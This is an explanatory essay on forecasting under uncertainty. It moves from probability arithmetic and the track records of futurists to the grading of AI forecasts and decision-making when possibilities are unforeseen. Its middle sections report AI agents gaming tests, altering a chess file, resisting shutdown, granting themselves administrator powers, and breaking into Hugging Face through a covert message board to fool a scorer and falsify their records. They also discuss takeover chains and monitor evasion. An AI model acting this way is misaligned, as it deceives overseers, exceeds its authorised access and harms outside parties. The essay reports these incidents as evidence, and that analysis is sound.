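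Dangers that strike before the system has learned about them are harder to allow for. If there are ten of these on the planet and each has a 2% chance of ending the mission, the system has an 82% chance of surviving them all. It can improve those odds by sending one of its ten machines ahead to touch, drill and drive over anything unfamiliar. If the system faces such dangers, its makers can predict with some confidence that it will do this, because losing one machine is a much smaller loss than losing the mission, whatever the system wants to build.

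Earlier, the makers gave the system a 90% chance of completing the telescope if that was its goal and the planet made it possible. The game results might persuade them to raise this to 95%, which would raise the whole forecast only from 65% to about 68%. They could learn more by running their own tests before launch. A separate team could build simulated planets with hidden rules, delayed effects and a few fatal traps, and keep the designs secret from everyone who trains the system. Each system would get one attempt per planet, and the team would count false conclusions as well as true ones. Some planets should have no usable metal, so the team can measure how long the system keeps digging.

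## Deciding how much detail a forecast can carry

The makers forecast a telescope by multiplying three probabilities, for the system's goal, the planet and the system's skill. A more detailed forecast requires multiplying more probabilities. If a story about the probe has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. That is true even if each step is the most likely one at that point.

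A broad claim can gain from similar arithmetic. Suppose the makers can think of five ways in which the planet's air could delay the first picture by a year or more: thick cloud, blowing dust, high winds, lightning and corrosion. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such delay is

$$1-(1-0.1)^5\approx 0.41.$$

The claim that the air will cause a delay of at least a year is therefore about four times as likely as any one story that would explain it. It leaves the cause open but specifies a minimum delay, so the makers can still check it.

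People can put too much detail into a forecast or too little. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a suspension after an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a motive for the suspension, which makes the forecast easier to believe even though the added detail makes it less likely.

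In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver made something like the opposite mistake. He listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and calculated that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. Trump won. Things with a 2% chance do happen, but a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A sceptic divides a claim into many steps, gives each a cautious probability without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and forgets that events may skip a step.

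Counting routes as independent can overstate the chance of a delay, because the routes may share a cause. All five delays require the planet to have air. If the chance of that is 50%, a delay with a 10% chance overall has a 20% chance given air, and the chance of at least one delay falls to $0.5\times(1-0.8^5)$, or about 34%. If a single storm would bring all five, the chance is 10%.

### Reading the record of long-range forecasts

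The arithmetic doesn't show how well people do at either kind of forecast. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found that he could learn little from it. Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use by some date between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate "reliable" meant. Others are precise, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000 (the measured figure was about 370). But hardly any forecasters gave probabilities, and we can seldom compare their results with those of a simple method, such as extending the trend. In most cases nobody had a firm plan to check the forecasts, so the forecasters had little reason to make them carefully.

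A good test needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between her probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. If she believes that rain has a 70% chance and says $q$, she should expect a penalty of

$$0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2.$$

If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, her expected squared error is smallest, at 0.21, when she says 70%. If she claims to be certain of rain, it rises to 0.30. A simple count of hits would not penalize her for claiming certainty, because both forecasts count as predicting rain.

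The psychologist Philip Tetlock came closest to a proper test. He asked experts questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he knew how well random guesses would do. The questions reached up to 25 years ahead, but most of the "long-term" ones that had come due when he published his results in 2005 covered only three to five years. Muehlhauser checked and found that expert accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. People often cite Tetlock for the stronger claim that it falls to chance after five years. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts up to 25 years old. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

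Technology forecasts have a longer record but have been scored more loosely. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser revisited the list in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016). A panel that Richard Albright consulted judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by 2000, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

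Holden Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In his Cold Takes post *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he explains that he wanted people who had thought seriously about things like AI but weren't famous merely for having been right. Arb found hundreds of predictions in the writers' non-fiction and had contractors score them. Of the predictions they could call simply right or wrong, somewhat under half were right.

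The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and scored their predictions for accuracy, giving Ray Kurzweil 7%, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had been too vague to score. He blames a habit of applying one big idea to every subject and exaggerating the facts to fit it. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and expected the annual gain to exceed a full year within ten years. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

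Predictions about AI itself have a poor reputation, partly because of *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and also earlier predictions whose dates had already passed. Most of the predictions had not come due, so the study is weaker evidence of how accurate they were than of whether the forecasters had any method that distinguished them from everyone else.

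### Why the counts disagree

The two scores that differ most are for the same list of predictions. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis reported that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions, or 86%, had been correct or nearly so. Luu scored the version of the list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%.

This can happen without dishonesty on either side. Suppose that out of 100 predictions, 10 came true on time, 20 came true late, 30 are too vague to settle and 40 were false. A strict scorer who counts only the predictions that clearly came true on time gives 10%. A scorer who accepts late predictions and drops the vague ones gives 30 out of 70, or 43%. A scorer who accepts late predictions and counts the vague ones as true gives 60 out of 100, or 60%.

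The choice of people and questions matters as well. Luu found the economist Bryan Caplan right 100% of the time, because Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash predictions. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% on much bolder claims, which may well be the better performance. Luu admits that he picked these two from memory, after every futurist on the independent list had done badly, so they can't show how common good forecasters are. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post about his essay, points out that he also counts the futurists' failures as evidence against today's long-range forecasts about AI. Karnofsky had already contrasted those forecasts with the science-fiction writers' predictions, writing that the AI forecasts draw on surveys of hundreds of researchers and thousands of hours of study, and that the people making them have generally practised matching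 probabilities to results. Such work should help, but nobody will know how much until more of the forecasts come due.

Luu's scores also differ by level of detail. Dixon was right on only 10% of specific claims but much better on the broad picture than the other futurists. The early leaders of Microsoft gave dates too vague to score, yet Luu found their view of which technologies would matter uncannily accurate. We would expect this pattern from the arithmetic, but a generous reader would also find it in any vague document, so specific claims and the broad picture need separate grades and equally strict tests.

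### Grading a detailed story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The scenario was never likely to be right in every part, but people can check its many claims one by one. The group did so in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which measures the pace of progress on a scale where 1 means progress matched the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

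| Subject | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but 7 of the 15 were about computing power, and the group didn't want that subject to dominate. The length of programming task that AI systems can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's own model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had published. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error. The prediction of how much AI speeds up research also got a low grade, mainly because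 the group had lowered its estimate of the initial speed-up, as one of the scenario's authors explained on the blog Second Thoughts.

The group judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule. It had correctly predicted that companies would find AI agents useful even though the agents often failed. It conceded that some descriptions were easy to get right because they were already true in April 2025. A reader on LessWrong objected that claims about a model's good behaviour can't be graded until something goes seriously wrong.

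The group's dates moved a good deal. In its early 2026 grading, it calculated that going from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take about two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, at the observed pace and allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates.

The next revision was larger. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that the company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of "AI 2027". All of them now expected a fully automated AI researcher,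 better than the best human teams, to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. The new figure doesn't replace the old grade of 65%, because the figure measures how much AI accelerates research, while the grade averaged many measures up to the end of 2025. But since one new estimate can move the forecast by a year or more, the forecast isn't precise enough to support plans that depend on the exact year.

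Other detailed forecasts have made similar errors. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led "AI 2027", forecast the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls that forecast astonishingly accurate but also lists its misses. It predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024 and an AI system beating people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted never arrived.

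Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI was close on spending and the price of computing, but it assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30% a year. Scott Alexander later put the real rate at 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243, so the error in this one estimate outweighed the accuracy of the others.

Ordinary forecasters were wrong too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey whose respondents expected a top score of 88% on the programming test by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. The respondents also underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

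### Kinds of behaviour that theorists foresaw

Theorists who wrote about AI before 2015 described kinds of behaviour and seldom gave dates. Omohundro described a chess robot that would resist being unplugged and break into other machines for the sake of playing chess. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warned of "perverse instantiation", in which a system meets the stated criterion for success in a way that defeats its makers' purpose. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

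In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told several models to win a game of chess against a much stronger program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to alter the file that recorded the position instead of playing on. Later that year Palisade gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown.

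Two researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the models might have put the assigned task above an ambiguous warning. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade answered with further tests in which several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even though the instructions forbade it. The experiments support the claim that a system may resist being switched off because it has something left to do. They are poor evidence that it values its own survival, which Omohundro's argument does not require.

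OpenAI published examples from its training runs in August 2026. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full marks. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site gave it no way to set one. It explored the computer, gave itself administrator powers and changed the time. Training rewarded both agents, and this sort of probing became more common as one of the runs went on.

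### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards and put the agents in isolated environments, but agents still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

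The agents were trying to pass a test. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Omohundro and Bostrom had foreseen this kind of behaviour, in which a system games its measure of success and takes unauthorised access because it is useful.

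Nobody had foreseen the combination of facts in the test environment. The environment had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible by the permitted method. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. A shared service for fetching software gave the agents somewhere to leave messages, and it had security flaws that its developer didn't know about. The agents also falsely believed that the scorer read their records, and this belief shaped much of what they did.

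OpenAI called the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That is only partly convincing, because people already knew many of the facts but nobody had put them together. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses how much the company had missed. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and in June staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The test's designers had estimated that 30 to 40% of its targets were impossible.

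An event that is unlikely for any one agent can also become likely when there are many agents. If each of 10,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and one board was enough because other agents could find it.

Cotra, whose 2020 forecast had been wrong about algorithms, was one of the three investigators. OpenAI had already announced the attack when she began, so she knew the outcome, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five details she still had wrong. She expected a few agents, not hundreds, assumed that reports of "notes" between them were garbled, and thought they wanted to steal answers. She also didn't expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the others, or to put so much work into falsifying their records.

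The investigation was limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, around 7% of which contained some falsified commands. How the behaviour arose in training was outside their remit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine that question in future cases, work that could take weeks or months.

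A safety team could have made a useful forecast in January 2026 without guessing any of the details. It might have predicted that before the end of the year, agents in some company's tests would gain access to an outside computer by a route the company had not listed. This forecast has a deadline and a clear test, and many different events would have made it true.

Cotra went on to argue that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Readers responded with both kinds of arithmetic. One listed seven ways a takeover might happen and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another took her to mean a chain of seven steps, from a hidden group of agents inside an AI company to control over governments that had come to depend on AI. If each step had an 80% chance, the whole chain would have a 21% chance. Some steps, such as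 companies continuing to train more capable models, are likelier than that, and others are less likely. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, and called the rest only plausible. Her critics can't refute the broad claim by finding a weak step in one chain, and describing the chain more vividly wouldn't support it either.

### What happened next

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that customers' versions have, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This is a large improvement, but on behaviour that OpenAI already knew to look for. Even if a model has no failures in $n$ independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.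 After 100 clean runs that is 3%, or 300 failures among 10,000 agents. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade monitoring.

OpenAI had to pull the next version, which would have been GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #188*. A forecaster who had taken "0%" as a sign that later Astra models would behave well would have been wrong about the next one. OpenAI did release a GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

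Mowshowitz wrote *AI #197* after American agencies and several technology companies called for a rapid change to new forms of encryption. In it, he warned that AI would gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance" and objected to claims that AI will do only the things on some list. Such a claim is stronger than it sounds, because it rules out every ability not on the list. If there are 20 unlisted abilities and each independently has a 5% chance of appearing, the chance that none appears is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

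### Predictions that did not come true

A sceptic can object that these examples were chosen with hindsight. Theorists wrote a great deal before 2015, and somebody looking back from 2026 will naturally quote the passages that resemble what happened. Answering this objection requires looking for their predictions that failed as well.

| Expectation before 2015 | What people had seen by late 2026 | Grade |
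|---|---|---|
| Systems will game their measure of success | Frequent cases in training and in tests | Right |
| Systems will break into other machines when it helps | The attack on Hugging Face | Right |
| Systems will resist shutdown | Some models did, at rates that depended heavily on the wording | Partly right |
| Systems will protect their own operation | Some agents in July ended their own runs to help others | Wrong in this case |
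| Systems will hide bad intentions until they are strong | The July agents wrote their plans down openly | Not seen |
| One project may leap far ahead of all the others | The leading American companies were within about two months of each other | Not so far |

Some of these grades are firmer than others. Defenders of convergence can fairly say that an agent may give up its own run if others will carry on the work, and Bostrom had made an exception for copies. But the more exceptions a theory has, the less a correct prediction supports it. The forecast of patient concealment is harder to grade, because a system that succeeded at it would look well behaved. The July agents tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer but hardly tried to deceive people. The forecast of a leap by a single project had no deadline, so it can't yet fail.

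Someone who had marked exams but never read Omohundro might also have expected gaming. How much an observation supports the theory therefore depends on how much more likely it was under the theory than on ordinary experience alone. Suppose gaming had a 95% chance under the theory and a 60% chance based on ordinary experience. Seeing it multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by only about 1.6. If a break-in at an outside company had a 30% chance under the theory and a 5% chance based on experience, seeing one multiplies the odds by 6. If agents ending their own runs had a 10% chance under the theory and a 30% chance based on experience, seeing that divides the odds by 3. Together, the three observations multiply the odds by about 3, whereas counting only the two that favour the theory would multiply them by 9.5.

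Scores for recent forecasts depend on the same choice of what to include. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from a well-known 2024 essay that expected human-level AI by 2027. It finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, which was that freely available models would fall behind. Supporters can report three out of four by leaving out the open and too-early predictions, while critics can count all eight and report three out of eight. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for either side to choose later what counts as a hit.

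## Choosing what to do when some possibilities have not been thought of

Graders can score only the possibilities that someone has written down, but the probe's makers have to pack and write orders for the others too. Only one entry on their list covers those, the catch-all "something not on my list". The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced the catch-all into the theory of scientific reasoning in 1970 so that scientists could give probabilities to their existing theories without assuming that one of them must be true.

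### Why the catch-all is easier to count than to value

People can sometimes estimate from a record how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a record of $N$ observations contains $n_1$ kinds of thing that occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{the next observation is of a new kind})\approx\frac{n_1}{N}.$$

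To see why, suppose we remove one observation from the record at random. Its kind will be missing from the rest only if that kind occurred once, and the chance of this is $n_1/N$. If earlier probes had 200 faults and 24 kinds of fault occurred only once, the next fault has about a 12% chance of being a new kind. The estimate assumes that the next fault comes from the same mix as the old ones, so on an unfamiliar planet the makers might reasonably use a higher estimate.

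We can't tell from the record how much damage a new kind of fault would do. The philosopher Wesley Salmon faced a similar problem in 1990 with theories that nobody has thought of yet. He wrote that to know how well they would explain a piece of evidence, we would have to predict the future course of science.

Some invented numbers show how much this ignorance can matter. An action gains 10 in the 80% of cases that the makers have foreseen. In the other 20%, it could bring anything from −100 to +100. If the average result in the unforeseen cases is $u$, the action's expected value is

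$$0.8\times10+0.2u=8+0.2u,$$

which lies between −12 and +28. The makers can't tell whether the action is worth taking, because that depends on whether $u$ is above −40.

If the makers could show that the catch-all's probability was only 5%, the expected value would lie between 4.5 and 14.5, and they could go ahead without knowing more about $u$. With these stakes, any probability below about 9% is low enough. But if the worst result were −1,000 instead of −100, the probability would have to be below about 1%, so the makers also need some limit on the harm.

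The makers may be able to choose between two options without knowing the full value of either. Suppose they are comparing two landing sites on the same plain. In the cases they have foreseen, the northern site gains 10 and the southern site gains 6. If whatever they have missed about the planet would affect both sites equally, the northern site is still better by 4.

| | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
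|---|---|---|
| Northern site | −12 | +28 |
| Southern site | −15.2 | +24.8 |
| Northern minus southern | +3.2 | +3.2 |

The two ranges overlap almost completely, but the northern site is better by 3.2 whatever $u$ is, because the same $u$ appears in both sums and cancels. If the unforeseen results at the two sites could differ by up to $d$, the northern site would still be better as long as $d$ was below 16. Landing is much harder to compare with staying in orbit. A danger in the soil can't reach a probe in orbit, so the unforeseen results could differ by as much as 200, and either option could be better.

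### When a new possibility comes to mind

Someone who thinks of a new possibility must also decide how to revise the old probabilities. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule they called reverse Bayesianism. In ordinary Bayesian learning, people rule out some possibilities and keep the ratios between the probabilities of the rest. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, people who add a possibility keep the ratios between the probabilities of the ones they already had.

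Say the makers give a 50% chance that the ground at the landing site is ice, 30% that it is rock and 20% that it is sand. A colleague then suggests a thin crust of salt, and they give this 10%. The rule keeps the ratios between the old figures, so these become 45%, 27% and 18%. If the list had included a catch-all, they could have taken the 10% from that and left the other figures alone, which would also have kept the ratios. The rule doesn't determine how much the new possibility should get.

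The probability assigned to the catch-all should sometimes grow. If the system reports a fault of a kind that nobody has seen before, the estimate from the fault record rises from 24/200 (12%) to 25/201 (about 12.4%). If it repeats a fault seen only once, the estimate falls to 23/201 (about 11.4%). So thinking of a possibility in advance moves some probability out of the catch-all, but encountering an unforeseen one in operation is a reason to expect more of them.

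The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the rule about ratios fails in ordinary cases. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after telling you she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair rather than being merely friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with friendship than it did before, although you had already considered both possibilities.

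The same thing could happen to the probe's makers. They began by thinking thick air and thin air equally likely. Then they noticed that the planet's light flickers. They expect a flicker with 60% probability if the air is thick, because moving clouds could cause it, and 20% if the air is thin, so the odds of thick air rose to 3 to 1. Now someone points out that the star may be flickering, and they give this a 50% chance. If it is, the planet's reflected light would flicker whatever the air is like. The chance of a flicker is then 80% with thick air and 60% with thin, so the odds fall to 4 to 3, and the probability of thick air falls from 75% to about 57%.

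The makers had assumed a steady star, and a defender of the rule can correctly answer that the odds are still 3 to 1 if the star is steady. But the makers need to know how likely thick air is without assuming that the star is steady. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the ratios stay the same when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare. A forecaster should therefore check whether the new possibility would explain the evidence behind the old odds before keeping them.

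### DiGiovanni's argument that altruists lose their bearings

For some goals, almost every consequence falls under the catch-all or under a description too vague to value. In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni restates an argument about such goals from his 2025 series of essays. It concerns impartial altruists, who want the best consequences for everyone, however distant in space or time.

1. To prefer one action on these grounds, you need a reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
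2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds. The actions are incomparable rather than equally good. If two options were exactly equal, a small bonus for one would make it better. But if the difference in value between landing and staying in orbit could be anywhere from −37 to +43, a bonus of 1 for landing doesn't settle which is better.

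DiGiovanni thinks people can still have reasons to be honest and compassionate, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also thinks the argument doesn't apply to everyday choices. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people lack precise models and miss possibilities in simple decisions too. DiGiovanni answers that the problem arises when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. By that standard, the makers of a superintelligent system can judge which of two landing sites is better for a telescope, but perhaps can't judge whether sending the system to another star will be good for everyone who will ever live.

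The simplest reply is that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel on average, because we have no idea which way they point. That amounts to setting $u$ to 0, which would make the action in the earlier example worth 8. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one new consequence should change our expectations about the others, which breaks the symmetry. A reader of *Cluelessness* welcomed this because it implies that we have some information about what we are unaware of. The objection isn't decisive, because expectations can balance before a discovery that would shift them, just as a coin that seems fair can deserve a probability of one half before a run of heads and not after. DiGiovanni's stronger argument is that not knowing the direction is no evidence of an exact balance.

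The philosopher Adam Elga argues that probabilities should always be precise. He imagines two bets, offered one after the other. Applied to life on the planet, one bet loses 10 if there is life and gains 15 if there isn't, while the other gains 15 if there is life and loses 10 if there isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5. But someone who says only that the chance of life is between 10% and 80% can't tell whether either bet is favourable by itself, and might decline both. DiGiovanni replies that arguments like this don't identify which option has the better consequences. A person with imprecise probabilities can also look ahead and take both bets.

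#### Comparing exposures

The cancellation at the two landing sites gives critics a better premise to attack, namely that all pairs of actions are incomparable. If two buttons have identical effects forever, except that one also relieves a headache, pressing that one is clearly better, however little we know about their other effects. The question is whether the options in a real choice are ever similar enough to compare in this way.

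Almost any act changes who meets whom, and so eventually which people exist, but for most small acts we have no reason to expect these changes to do more good than harm, or the reverse. The philosopher Hilary Greaves separated such cases from those in which we have serious reasons on both sides and can't weigh them. Warning the public about dangerous AI is a case of the second kind, because it may have led some people to work on safety and others to found the companies that build the systems. We therefore can't assume that the effects cancel out when deciding whether to give such warnings, though we may be able to when choosing between two wordings of the same warning.

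#### Acting in order to learn

dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, wrote programs to simulate agents in this predicament, because he thought the debate over whether acting on a best guess works better had turned into an exchange of intuitions. His case for action is that it brings in evidence. An agent that won't try anything it can't rank never gathers the experience it would need to rank it.

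The probe's system could often escape this trap by trying an action on a small scale first. Trying the action from the earlier example at a tenth of the size would risk an expected loss of at most 1.2, and the system could then stop after a bad result or continue after a good one. This works if the small trial reveals whatever the makers missed. It fails if the harm doesn't shrink with the trial, as when a single drill hole wakes something in the ground, or if the harm arrives centuries later. Most of the results that matter most to the impartial altruist come that late. If a simulated world lets the benefits of learning accumulate for ever, it should let harms do the same, so its programmer's choices largely determine which agents do best.

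#### Setting the problem aside

*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the pragmatic response that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose anything, so we lose nothing by assuming that he is wrong. But people have other reasons for acting, and they should act on those if impartial altruism gives no guidance.

DiGiovanni developed a related idea, bracketing, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Bracketing means setting aside considerations that leave it unclear which option is better, and deciding by the rest. Someone who brackets the far future would probably work on present suffering. The method's weak point is that its result can depend on how a planner groups considerations. Whether a well-understood benefit counts can depend on whether it is grouped with an unclear side effect.

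An essay competition for critiques of cluelessness drew 76 entries, according to *Results cluelessness critiques competition*, and people debated the selected replies during EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026. The three judges withheld a top prize of up to $50,000 and reported that the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so this is weak evidence that the replies fail. The cluelessness argument seems to defeat anyone who claims to know that a policy is best for the whole future. It has much less force against a planner who compares two similar options or has a limited goal, such as building a telescope within fifty years.

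### Stating how much a model may have missed

Forecasters who agree about all of this can still misunderstand each other's numbers. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Ngo (2023) describes how some people report the probability their model of the world implies, while others first adjust it for flaws and gaps in the model. Ngo calls these flaws and gaps Knightian uncertainty, using the term more broadly than Knight did. Someone who makes this adjustment might be unable to imagine humans ever cooperating with aliens and still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because so many ideas about aliens have yet to occur to anyone.

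Ngo thinks the mismatch spoils arguments about AI. One person gives a 90% chance of catastrophe. The other takes this as a claim to have allowed for every possibility, replies that nobody can see the future so clearly, and never asks about the reasons. Ngo says this happened in his own debate with Yudkowsky. He suggests saying instead, "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive." A listener can then examine those paths, however much she would allow for ones nobody has thought of.

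When a number is unavoidable, he prefers to split it into three parts. If the model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong, she reports 63% catastrophe, 7% no catastrophe and 30% unknown. People often add the unknown part to whichever side they think needs less proof, so two people with the same beliefs could report a 63% and a 93% chance of catastrophe.

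Several readers pointed out that allowing for error in a model doesn't always make a forecast milder. The effect depends on what the forecaster would believe without the model. Suppose the model puts catastrophe at 90% and she gives it a weight of 70%. If she would otherwise put catastrophe at 10%, her overall figure is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. If she would otherwise put it at 90%, her overall figure is still 90%. One reader said that failing to predict basic facts about AI made him more pessimistic, because it is hard to make something safe when you can't predict it.

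One reader objected more strongly to people who use the allowance for unconsidered possibilities to end the discussion. He saw no argument in just saying that a whole subject is incalculable because there are too many possibilities. By that reasoning, someone could reject the claim that perfect play in tic-tac-toe ends in a draw. He did accept demands for stronger evidence, and demonstrated limits such as the number of pinball bounces anyone can predict. Anyone who thinks a model has missed a great deal should be able to give a reason, such as a record of surprises in similar subjects.

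The objection doesn't count against Ngo, because he would base the allowance on the kind of evidence behind a model, including how long the person who holds it has thought about the subject and how many of her predictions have come true. Another reader recommended naming the assumptions that would invalidate the model if they were false. Ngo replied that this helps only with doubts people can name. He worries more that a central concept, such as an AI system "bootstrapping" itself to greater ability, may turn out not to describe anything important.

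He also thinks the allowance seldom changes what people should do, because the best plan is usually the one their models support. That is true when the options are equally exposed to possibilities nobody has thought of. When they aren't, as with landing and staying in orbit, the size of the allowance can determine which option is best.

### Looking for a choice that survives many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making for planners who can't agree on the odds. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners start with some policies and look for futures in which each would fail, instead of settling on a forecast and looking for the best policy under it, as they usually do.

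The planners list their options, their goals and whatever they are unsure of. A computer then runs every option through hundreds or thousands of futures that combine the uncertain factors in different ways. The planners search the results for the conditions that make a promising option do badly. A water agency in southern California found that its plan was most at risk if rainfall dropped sharply while climate change cut its imported supply and less water soaked into the ground. They then try to repair the option, often by adding a signal to watch for and a step to take if it appears, and then run the tests again.

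To compare options without probabilities, they can use regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. The makers were choosing between a parachute and rockets. Somebody has since thought of high winds, which would drag a parachute across the rocks, and somebody else has proposed packing a small parachute with small rockets. Each cell gives the result, with the regret in brackets.

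| Landing gear | Thick, calm air | Thick air, high winds | Little or no air | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 100 (0) | 30 (30) | 0 (60) | 60 |
| Rockets | 60 (40) | 60 (0) | 60 (0) | 40 |
| Small parachute and small rockets | 75 (25) | 55 (5) | 50 (10) | 25 |

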